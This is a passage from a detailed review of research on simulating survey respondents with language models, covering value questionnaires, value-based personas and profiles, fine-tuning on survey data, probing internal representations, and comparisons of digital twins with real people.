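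The circle is continuous, so researchers can divide it more finely. A newer version has 19 values and separates personal safety from the safety of society, for example. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that across 82 countries, individuals differ greatly in their priorities, but most societies' average priorities follow a similar order. Value scores should therefore be more useful for distinguishing Carol from Ruth than for distinguishing countries.

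### Portraits and centred scores

Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, for example "It is important to her to have a good time". Respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", so they don't have to name or rank any values.

The portraits also avoid current issues. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) warns against inferring people's values from their opinions, because people with different values can give the same answer, as Ruth and Len did about armed teachers.

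The shortest version of the questionnaire has 21 portraits and takes two to five minutes to complete, but it has only two portraits for most values. Its average reliability is 0.57, where 1 would mean that the answers about each value agreed perfectly. The 57-portrait version takes four to eight minutes and has an average reliability of 0.72 across the 19 values.

People use the answer scale differently. Suppose Carol scores 6 for security, 5 for tradition and 4 for stimulation, while Ruth scores 4, 3 and 2. The raw scores suggest that stimulation matters as much to Carol as security does to Ruth. Centring subtracts each person's own average:

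uᵥ = xᵥ − x̄

Here xᵥ is the person's score for value v and x̄ is her average over the whole questionnaire. If these three were the only values, the averages would be 5 and 3, and both women would have corrected scores of +1, 0 and −1. Schwartz recommends this kind of correction because attitudes depend on trade-offs between values, and therefore on how important each value is relative to the others. GESIS, a German social science institute, gives the same advice to users of the 21-portrait version.

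Centring can remove useful information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that someone who rates every value highly may really be more guided by values, rather than just inclined to give high ratings. In five samples, the single factor that best explained how ratings varied accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation, and it was almost identical to people's average ratings. Centring removes nearly all of that variation. This seems reasonable for a question that sets one value against another, but the average might be worth keeping for a question about whether life has a sense of direction.

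### Training a model towards a set of values

In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, to answer as a group with particular values would. They call this value injection.

1. They set a target score from 1 to 6 for each of the ten values. To get realistic targets, they sorted 54,763 people from 28 European countries into 100 clusters with similar values and averaged each cluster. They added the 28 national averages, which made 128 targets.
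2. They took a collection of short arguments with labels for the values each one expresses, and looked up the target's scores for those values. If the lowest score was at least 3, they trained the model to write "I would say" followed by the argument. Otherwise it learned to write "I would not say".
3. They also trained the model to rate how much like it each argument was, using the target's score as the right answer. A score of 5.2 became 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest.
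4. They gave the model questions from the European Social Survey and compared its answers with those of the group whose values it had learned.

The second step is crude. If an argument for protecting a forest expresses both universalism, which the group scores at 5, and conformity, which it scores at 2, the model learns to reject the argument.

The table shows mean squared errors, with every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower is better. The first two models received the target scores and definitions of the values in a prompt.

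| Model | Media and trust | Well-being | Politics | Democracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, prompt only | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.281 | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, prompt only | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.106 | 0.216 | 0.169 |
| LLaMA, trained on arguments | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.272 | 0.238 | 0.174 |
| LLaMA, trained on ratings | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.052 | 0.099 |
| LLaMA, trained on both | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.099 |

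Training on both tasks beat prompting on average, but ChatGPT did better on politics even though it often declined to answer. Adding the arguments to the ratings improved predictions about politics but worsened those about democracy by about the same amount.

An average squared error of 0.099 is not small, since its square root is 0.31, nearly a third of the scale. If the correct answers were group averages spread evenly from 0 to 1, always guessing the midpoint would give an error of 1/12, or 0.083. Real group averages tend to cluster nearer the middle, which would make the midpoint even harder to beat. The comparison includes neither that baseline nor a demographic prompt, so it can't show that values predict opinions better than demographics do. The method also needs a separately trained model for every target, and Kang and colleagues tested it only on groups.

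### Personas built from survey answers about values

Abels and colleagues, whose correction for overly narrow answers came up earlier, did compare values with demographics. They based their personas on the World Values Survey questions behind a well-known cultural map, rather than on Schwartz's theory. The map places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression.

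To simulate Moldova, for example, the researchers draw respondents from the Moldovan survey and turn each one's answers to the map's questions into short descriptions, which form a persona. They give a model one persona at a time and record the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a new question. They then average these probabilities over all the personas and calibrate the result with their correction.

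The study tested 12 models on 35 other questions from the same survey. Nine of the ten countries were at the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Japan and Sweden, and the tenth was Britain. The alternatives were to ask how a typical human would answer, to ask how a typical person from the country would answer, or to use demographic personas.

Value personas predicted countries' average answers more accurately than the other prompts in most combinations of model and country. The other prompts already did fairly well for Britain, and the largest gains came in countries such as Ghana that probably appear less often in the training text. Naming the country helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little, which suggests that the value descriptions already contained much of what a model would infer from nationality. Using only a few personas produced most of the gain.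 Calibration then brought the spread of answers much closer to that of real people.

The descriptions also worked better than giving the model the same survey answers in question-and-answer form. The earlier study of personas built from the General Social Survey did not include this comparison.

It is less clear that the advantage over demographics comes from values. The cultural map draws on attitudes to religion, authority and family, and the test questions ask how important religion is, whether divorce is justifiable and whether children suffer when their mothers work. A persona could therefore contain an opinion very close to the one the model had to predict, as Carol's past answers about guns did. Part of the advantage may come from including past opinions. The method also requires a survey of the population it simulates, and Abels and colleagues warn that accurate averages don't imply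 accurate predictions for individuals.

### Written profiles of individuals

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison for individuals. One model reads some of a person's past answers and writes a short description of the values that seem to explain them. A second model is fine-tuned to predict the person's other answers from that description. The researchers also trained versions of the second model that were given demographics, the past answers themselves or no personal information instead, and tested every version on people who weren't in the training data.

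They measured how useful each kind of information was by how much it reduced the prediction error:

information = loss without it − loss with it

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If past answers reduced the loss from 1.00 to 0.80 and a value profile reduced it to 0.85, the profile would have kept 75% (0.15/0.20) of the useful information in the past answers.

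The researchers used six datasets, four of which were large enough for firm conclusions. Those four covered US opinions (OpinionQA), hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgments. On all four, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the past answers. They were more informative than demographics on every dataset that had demographics except OpinionQA, where party and ideology strongly predict people's answers. That exception matters here because OpinionQA is the dataset closest to Carol's question.

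Sorting OpinionQA respondents into just two profiles kept 51% of the information. One group was almost entirely conservative and the other mostly liberal, although the profiles had been written without demographic information. Four profiles predicted opinions better than people's stated ideology did, and eight did about as well as giving everyone their own profile. On toxicity, by contrast, the groups did not follow demographic lines and differed mainly in how easily people took offence.

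These profiles are inferred from answers rather than measured with a questionnaire, and some read more like summaries of opinions than values. One describes a person as economically conservative but populist on trade. The past answers themselves predicted best, so they are the better choice when only accuracy matters. The advantage of a written profile is that Carol could read it and correct what it gets wrong about her. Her correction would probably have a sensible effect on the predictions. Given two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities for an OpinionQA question, another model matched them correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

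### Picking the values that matter to a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use measured values to make a model's advice reflect the user's priorities. They say explicitly that they aren't trying to predict what the user would choose, so their results are evidence about how to answer Carol, not about how to predict her opinions.

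Their method starts from an idea of Schwartz's, that a value influences an action according to how important it is to the person and how relevant it is to the situation. They multiply the two:

sᵥ = uᵥ × rᵥ

Here uᵥ is the person's centred score for value v, and rᵥ is a relevance score of 0, 0.5 or 1 that a language model assigns after reading the question. The method keeps the two values with the highest results.

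Suppose Carol asks whether to sell her house and move across the country to help with her grandchildren. The table uses invented scores for four of the 19 values.

| Value | Carol's priority | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal security | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Caring for people close to her | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Stimulation | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |

The method selects caring and personal security. It excludes tradition, her highest priority, because the model rated it irrelevant. Stimulation is relevant but matters less to her than her other values, so the prompt lists it as a lower priority. The advice might then be to move, but rent out the house first in case things go badly.

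Taken literally, the formula has a flaw, because an irrelevant value scores 0 and so outranks any relevant value that the person ranks below her average. If Carol asked about a parachute jump and only stimulation and hedonism were relevant, both with negative scores, the top two values would both be irrelevant.

There are three ways to apply the selected values. The simplest is to name and define them in the prompt. The second, activation steering, calculates how the model's internal numbers differ between text that expresses a value and text that doesn't, then adds that difference while the model writes its advice. The third is to train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers attached to the model, for each value. The training uses pairs of replies and makes the one that expresses the value more likely.

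### How well the advice matched people's values

The profiles came from 959 people in a nationally representative US sample who had completed the 57-portrait questionnaire. The researchers picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each value. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. The final test used 132 of them that had not been used in training, which gave 20,064 replies across the 152 profiles for each form of personalisation. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

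Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the relevant values have the same order of emphasis in the reply as they do for the person, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also accounts for the size of the differences, and lower is better. GPT-4o scored the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Rank correlation | Divergence | Reasoning |
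|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

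Age, gender, party and ethnicity made practically no difference to how well the model's answers matched people's opinions. The full profile helped, the selected values helped more, and combining the selected values with adapters worked best. The four conditions that need only a prompt ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with correlations of 0.064, 0.067, 0.214 and 0.354.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit the improvement over the full profile to choosing relevant values and contrasting them with less important ones. The contrast seems to matter most. When they removed the list of lower priorities, in a test on half as many replies, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly what the full profile had achieved. Naming only two values to favour therefore worked about as well as listing all 19.

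Work on predicting survey answers gives some reason to be cautious about discarding the rest of a profile. In *ValueSim*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 232 of a person's World Values Survey answers into a life story. They report accuracy more than 10% higher than when a model retrieved only the answers relevant to each question. Their method also had the model analyse each person from three psychological angles, so the gain may not come entirely from the fuller profile.

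The match was uneven, and advice was hardest to steer towards self-enhancement, meaning power, achievement and wealth. Among people grouped by their highest value, the best method's correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. For the worst-served group, the full profile's correlation was only 0.04. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models' usual caution and concern for others interfere. An ambitious person who asks whether to take a promotion would then get advice that fits her less well than Carol's advice fits Carol.

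Models wrote the dilemmas, labelled the relevant values and scored the replies. The same kind of relevance label determined both which values to steer towards and which values counted in the score. This probably favours methods that select relevant values over methods that use the full profile.

Two studies used human raters to check parts of the result. In one, 51 participants rated how strongly replies expressed particular values on a six-point scale. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised their ratings of those values slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62, and left the others unchanged. Their ratings correlated moderately with the model's (0.48). In the other study, 52 people rated the reasoning in the best-matched replies at 3.88, well above GPT-4o's rating of 3.41, so the loss of quality in the table may be exaggerated. Neither study tested whether people found advice based on their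 own values more useful.

### When general values don't settle a particular case

All of this assumes that a person's general priorities carry over to particular situations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a dataset called Re³Culture. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed the 21-portrait questionnaire. They then answered questions about realistic situations, and chose and ranked the values that guided each answer.

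The researchers took pairs of values that a person had ranked differently in a situation and checked whether that person's questionnaire put them in the same order. It did so about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Profiles from people with very different values did worse, so the questionnaire does measure something about a person's values, but it is a poor predictor of which value they will rank higher in a given situation.

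The weight participants gave to different values varied greatly by topic. On law, rights and social justice, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction more weight (0.361 against 0.115).

The 53% figure may be somewhat too pessimistic. The short questionnaire is not very reliable, and using a language model to translate the values people named into Schwartz's ten would have added errors. Reasonable people could also put different values first in the situations used. But people are most likely to want advice in such situations, so the result is a serious problem for any method that relies on general priorities. Relevance scores don't solve it, because the participants had already chosen the values they considered relevant, and the order of those values still changed from one situation to the next.

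Schwartz says that people's priorities in a situation may vary around their general ones. Asking a model to work out this variation may not help. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, simulated users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare and compared the results with those users' real behaviour. The simulated users' values varied 7% more than the real users' at the lowest level of prompted reasoning about values, and 35% and 41% less at two higher levels. The extra reasoning improved predictions of review ratings but worsened predictions of where people would go next. A separate model trained on real behaviour to choose among possible actions reduced the difference in variation to 1%.

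It is safer to measure values in a context close to the decision. Schwartz notes that researchers can change the questionnaire's instructions to ask about a particular context, such as work or family. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that priorities were more alike within a topic than across topics. A pollster interested in guns could ask Carol what matters most to her when she thinks about guns in her own home. But asking for her opinion would take hardly any longer, and none of these studies tests whether a value questionnaire predicts opinions better than the same number of related survey questions. An assistant can handle this more easily. If Carol's question involves a conflict between her grandchildren and her safety, it can ask her which matters more this time.

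## Training a model on survey answers

A pollster can't always go back and ask Carol what matters to her, but may have thousands of answers that other people gave to other questions. Fine-tuning can use all of these answers, while a prompt has room for only a few.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, distinguish prompting, which changes the information a model gets, from training, which changes how the model uses it. Training is therefore worth considering when the prompt already contains the right facts but the predictions are still poor. The pollster needs a model that allows fine-tuning and a large collection of human answers to similar questions. One trained model can serve many groups because the prompt still names the group, whereas Kang and colleagues' value injection needed a new model for every set of values.

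### One person's answer or a group's shares

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. To predict individuals, the usual loss is

loss = −log q(a)

where q(a) is the probability the model gives to the answer the person chose. If the model gives Carol's answer, "a fair amount", a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. When the model has to write the answer in words, the loss adds up −log q for each token.

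To predict a group, the loss compares two sets of shares:

loss = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the group that chose option k, and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The loss is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the hundred Republicans who split 15, 25, 35 and 25 across the four options, a model that gives every option an equal share has a loss of 0.04. A model that puts 97% on "not too much" and 1% on each of the others has a loss of 1.66, because it nearly rules out answers that most of the group gave.

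Suppose we train on the hundred Republicans one at a time, with a prompt that says only "Republican". Their average loss is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, which differs from the group loss by a constant, so both are lowest when the model's probabilities match the group's shares. Training on individuals therefore doesn't make a model overconfident, unlike training only on each group's most common answer. Suh and colleagues compared these targets on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.173 before training. Training on the most common answer alone reduced it to 0.163, training on 100 copies of each question with answers in the right proportions to 0.107, and training on the shares themselves to 0.106.

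### Training on Chain-of-Opinion's output

Do and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and two of FlanT5, a Google model tuned to follow instructions, to predict individuals' survey answers. All four models have fewer than a billion parameters. The researchers drew 30,000 examples at random from OpinionQA and had ChatGPT carry out the first three steps of Chain-of-Opinion (COO) on each. The models learned to write the person's answer from the attributes ChatGPT kept, the eight opinions it ranked highest, its text about the person's values, beliefs and norms (the VBN text), and the question with its options.

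The table shows the accuracy of models trained with different inputs, on the same 5,603 test questions as before.

| Input | GPT-2 base | GPT-2 large | FlanT5 base | FlanT5 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facts about the person | 36.28% | 21.94% | 48.98% | 39.83% |
| All attributes, eight closest opinions | 21.23% | 24.94% | 55.00% | 54.94% |
| Selected facts | 25.05% | 29.54% | 57.45% | 59.00% |
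| Selected facts and VBN text | 26.17% | 30.21% | 59.62% | 60.13% |

Do and colleagues report gains of "up to 23%". That figure comes from GPT-2 base, whose score rose from 21.23% to 26.17% with COO's data. This is a gain of 4.94 percentage points, or 23% of the starting score. But the same model scored 36.28%, about ten points more, when given no facts about the person.

The GPT-2 models probably never learned to handle the longer inputs. They had to write out an answer, and a reply that matched none of the options would presumably have counted as wrong, which could push accuracy below random guessing. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 base may have scored well without a persona because it had already seen public polling data. That explains little, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 large on the same text and it scored only 21.94% without a persona. Earlier exposure to polling data also wouldn't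 explain why adding facts made the smaller model so much worse.

FlanT5 large is better evidence than FlanT5 base, which gained nearly as much on average but lost accuracy on six topics. FlanT5 large gained 5.19 points over the plain list of facts, and its accuracy rose on all 15 topics. Selecting the facts accounts for 4.06 of those points and the VBN text for 1.13, or about 63 answers. As with the prompts, there was no control text without the VBN terms, so ChatGPT's commentary might have helped just as much under other headings.

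### Shared questions and shared people

FlanT5 large slightly outscored GPT-4 with COO prompts (59.42%), but the comparison isn't fair. Do and colleagues say only that the 30,000 training examples differ from the test examples. Each example is one person's answer to one question, so the same questions almost certainly appeared in both sets, answered by different people. A random draw of 30,000 would include each of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions about 20 times. The trained models could therefore learn which answers are popular, an advantage GPT-4 didn't have.

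The same people could also appear in both the training and test sets. If the researchers drew from everyone in OpinionQA, few of the 375 test respondents would have been in the training set, since thousands of people answered each survey. If they drew from a smaller pool, the model might have trained on Carol's other answers about guns before it predicted this one. The paper doesn't make clear which pool they used.

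The comparison between inputs still holds if every version trained on the same examples. The results support the claim that selected facts help a small model predict new people's answers to old questions. They don't show that it could predict answers to questions nobody has asked before, for which pollsters most need a simulation. The small model also needs ChatGPT to prepare the input for each new prediction.

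### Learning how groups divide

Suh and colleagues kept their training and test questions separate. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,229 training questions from Pew surveys with the response distributions of 22 US groups. Because they tested on OpinionQA, they left out the surveys it draws on and checked for questions that were nearly identical in meaning. They also tested on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs.

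They trained four base models using adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for two of the models, where lower is better. The last row compares people with a fresh sample drawn from the same people.

| Prediction | OpinionQA, Llama 2 7B | OpinionQA, Llama 3 70B | GSS, Llama 2 7B | GSS, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
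| Best prompt without training | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Resampled people | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The paper reports a reduction of 32% to 46% on OpinionQA, but its results for the four models show 32% to 40%. The higher figure seems to come from a different measure, how much of the gap between the prompt and the resampled people was closed by training, which averaged 46.7% for Llama 2 7B. The gain is large either way, but it would be smaller against a strong prompt, because the untrained Llama 2 7B did hardly better than giving every answer an equal share.

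Pew surveys members of a standing panel, so some of the same people probably answered both the training and the OpinionQA questions. This overlap matters little for group percentages, and the results are about as good on the GSS, which has different respondents.

The model also improved on groups missing from its training data. SubPOP contains no distributions for age groups, yet training closed about 45% of the gap for them, compared with 30% for Orthodox Christians. Some of this improvement could come from learning what Americans in general think, so the researchers checked whether the group named in the prompt made a difference. They gave the model one education level and compared its answers with those of people at every level. The trained model's answers matched people with similar schooling better than people with very different schooling, as real answers do. The untrained model showed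 no such pattern.

The effect of training varied widely by topic. For the three smaller models, training cut the distance by 54% to 67% on questions about trust in science, but by only 24% to 30% on questions about guns. None of the training surveys was devoted to guns, so a pollster interested in Carol's question has good reason to add some gun questions to the training data.

More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance between Mistral 7B's answers and people's answers from 0.096 to about 0.07. That is still more than twice the distance between people's answers and a resample of those same answers.

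### Learning how countries divide

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss on the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on one set of countries and questions, then tested them on new countries, new questions or both. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with another chosen at random.

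The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon value, so higher is better.

| Test | Prompt only | Trained, random country | Trained, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
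| Middle-income countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Middle-income countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

Predicting answers to new questions was much harder than predicting answers from new countries. After training on dozens of countries' answers to a question, the model can predict the answers from a new country, such as Kenya, fairly well by repeating a typical country's answer.

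Training raised the average score by 0.210, and 0.173 of that gain remained in the control, where the prompt named the wrong country. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer surveys. The share is so high partly because this model scored so poorly before training. Its base version scored 0.765 before training and 0.812 after, and about half of that smaller gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country.

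Shuffling the answer options lowered the model's score about as much as naming the wrong country did. On the training questions in African countries, for instance, the score fell from 0.881 to 0.820. Cao and colleagues consider the effect small compared with the benefit of training, but it means the model had partly learned where popular answers tend to appear in the list. A pollster should therefore shuffle the options during training as well as in the final prompts.

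Training also raised the same model's score on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten varied countries. But all the models understated the differences between countries, and Cao and colleagues advise against using them to simulate surveys for now.

### Polls that don't look like surveys

Mao and colleagues tested three of the SubPOP models on social media polls. In each prompt, they described the platform, the topic and recent events, and asked the model to reason before filling in percentages in a structured format. Scores are on the Wasserstein-based scale used earlier, where predicting equal shares for every answer scores 0.701.

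| Model | Trained on SubPOP | General instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.805 | 0.844 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.774 | 0.807 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.808 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys, which strip away social context, harms a model's ability to predict opinion elsewhere. Their comparison can't show this, because Suh and colleagues had trained base models to put probabilities on answer letters after a short prompt, while the general versions had learned to follow long instructions, as this test required. A fair test would read the letter probabilities from the SubPOP models and include the same base models without SubPOP training. The practical advice is still to use a trained model only in the format it was trained on, and to check it against a sample of the polls it has to predict.

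### Correcting the worst cases

A developer who finds that a model misrepresents a few groups might train it on those groups alone. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with three open models and 63 personas, which combined country (the United States, Poland or China), sex, age and education. They picked the five personas each model represented worst and trained an adapter on fewer than 1,200 examples, which took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

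Training Bielik-11B, a Polish model, reduced its average error on the five worst-ranked personas by 16.8%, and all five improved. Afterwards, the worst-ranked personas were all elderly Chinese people, whereas the original five were all Americans. This change doesn't prove harm by itself, because other personas can rank worst once the original five improve. But Czolgowski and Iyasele also broke the results down by country and concluded that training had moved the bias instead of removing it.

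Suh and colleagues used the same number of training examples for each of their 22 groups, and training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap for every group. Balanced training seems the safer choice. If a developer can train on only a few groups, the test should include all the others.

### Opinions that the output doesn't show

Training may work partly by helping a model express what it has already learned. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a study by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, looked for this knowledge inside the model.

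A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A final step, called the unembedding, converts the last list into a probability for every possible token. A probe is a small separate predictor that reads one of these lists. Papernotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a summary of the study, describes how it works:

1. Give the model a prompt that names a group and asks a survey question.
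2. Record the list of numbers, x, from one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries.
3. Predict the share of the group choosing option k as exp(θₖ · x) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ · x), where θₖ is a list of weights for that option.
4. Adjust the weights until the predictions match real survey results, leaving the model itself unchanged.
5. Test the probe on questions it hasn't seen.

For Llama, the probe's predictions were closer to people's answers than the model's own token probabilities were. Their Kullback-Leibler divergence from those answers was 66% lower on questions with two options and 52% lower on questions with three. According to Jahanparast and colleagues, the probe rivals fine-tuning while using nearly 300 times less computation.

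The information appeared by the middle layers and was still there in the last one, which suggests that the problem lies in the unembedding. The researchers confirmed this by retraining only that step, which Papernotes reports gave 75% to 78% of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the strong preference for the letter A that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, since a model can contain useful information about Republicans and still favour a particular letter when it answers.

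We should be a little careful about calling all of this knowledge, because the probe learns from real survey results and can pick up general patterns in how people answer, as Cao's models did. A version of Cao's control, with the wrong group in the prompt, would show how much of the improvement depends on the group.

The study suggests that a poor score from token probabilities is weak evidence that a model lacks information about a group. Adding more facts about Carol to the prompt may not help if the problem lies in the last step, where the model produces its answer. The easiest thing to try is a different answer format, such as the stated percentages that worked better in Meister and colleagues' tests. The probe beat token probabilities, but that doesn't show whether it would also beat stated percentages.

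Training a probe requires human answers and access to the model's internal numbers, which companies usually keep private. With a closed model, a pollster who has human answers can use them to correct the percentages the model gives. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), this kind of correction raised the score for matching the answers of Americans aged 18 to 29 from 68.9 to 83.2 out of 100 for OLMo 2 7B, a small open model. Claude 3.5's score rose from 92.5 to 92.6, and Qwen 2.5 72B's fell slightly.

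## Comparing simulated respondents with real ones

After choosing the facts, writing the prompts and perhaps training the model, a pollster has a file of simulated answers that looks just like survey data. Several large studies have compared such files with real people's answers. Many of them used digital twins, which are simulated respondents that each copy one real person, based on their recorded answers.

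### What to compare

A fair test uses questions whose answers are in neither the persona profiles nor the model's training data. If Carol's profile says that some of the guns in her home are loaded, asking whether she keeps them all unloaded is not a useful test, because the profile already contains the answer. The training data may also include the results of old polls, so it is safest to use a poll conducted after that data ends.

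Matching the overall result isn't enough either. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a law, and the two parties are the same size. Both simulations in the table get the national figure of 50% exactly right.

| Support for the law (%) | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Simulation A: each persona gives its party's most common answer | 100 | 0 | 50 |
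| Simulation B: 30% of personas in each party have the wrong label | 58 | 42 | 50 |

The real gap between the parties is 40 points. Simulation A makes it 100 and Simulation B makes it 16, but the errors cancel out in the total.

A simulation can also match the average of real answers but not their spread. If half a town answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, a simulation in which everyone answers 3 has the right average. Comparing standard deviations reveals the error, because the standard deviation is 2 for the town and 0 for the simulation.

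### Twins built from 500 answers

Toubia and colleagues' public dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 2,000 US adults' answers to over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In its first test, simulated twins built from these answers scored 72% on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. That is 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions again. The twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. The test had no demographic baseline.

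For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each person's digital twin, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

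| Facts in the prompt | Accuracy, with credit for near misses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The rich profiles improved the correlation but were no more accurate than demographics, since a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. For example, suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given rich profiles might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but the twins with rich profiles get the order right. They could help a campaign guess which of two voters is more open to a policy, but not how either would answer.

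The twins' predictions of a whole group's average were typically off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that a random sample of about 10 people would be as accurate.

The study identifies five distortions:

| Distortion | What the twins did |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | Gave answers closer to those of demographic personas than to those of the people they copied |
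| Uneven representation | Matched people better if they had more education, higher incomes, moderate politics or moderate religious attendance |
| Ideological bias | Trusted other people more, and accepted hiring algorithms and targeted advertising more readily |
| Hyper-rationality | Knew the right answers to factual questions and avoided common errors of judgment |

The evidence for the top two is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who knows little about each person should give answers that vary less than people's do, because the best guess is usually near the average. A model's answers to two prompts will also tend to agree with each other more than with a person's answers, which are partly random. Low variation is a serious fault if a pollster treats the twins as a sample of the public, but it doesn't show that the individual predictions are bad.

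The study also shows why new questions matter. People tend to keep whatever option they start with. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment, probably because the model's training data described that experiment, but they didn't show it in a newly designed one.

Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Much of the problem seems to lie in the profiles, since even decision trees trained on 650 other people's answers to the same question reached a correlation of less than 0.29 using the full profiles.

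### Twins built from interviews

Park and colleagues got much better results from two-hour interviews. The often-quoted 85% comes from the 2024 version of the study and is relative to how consistently people gave the same answers when retested. In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 69.4% of GSS answers exactly from interviews alone, or 87% of the retest figure. It did equally well from survey answers alone (69.3%). Accuracy was 72.8% with interviews and survey answers combined, and 60.4% with demographics.

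Interviews and surveys also reduced most distortions, without removing them.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in a question's mean, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
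| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The twins also became more individual. Those given only demographics agreed with a persona-free prompt 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time. Those given interviews and surveys agreed with the persona-free prompt 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time. Accuracy also became more even across political groups, with the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups falling from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same size as the gap in people's own consistency.

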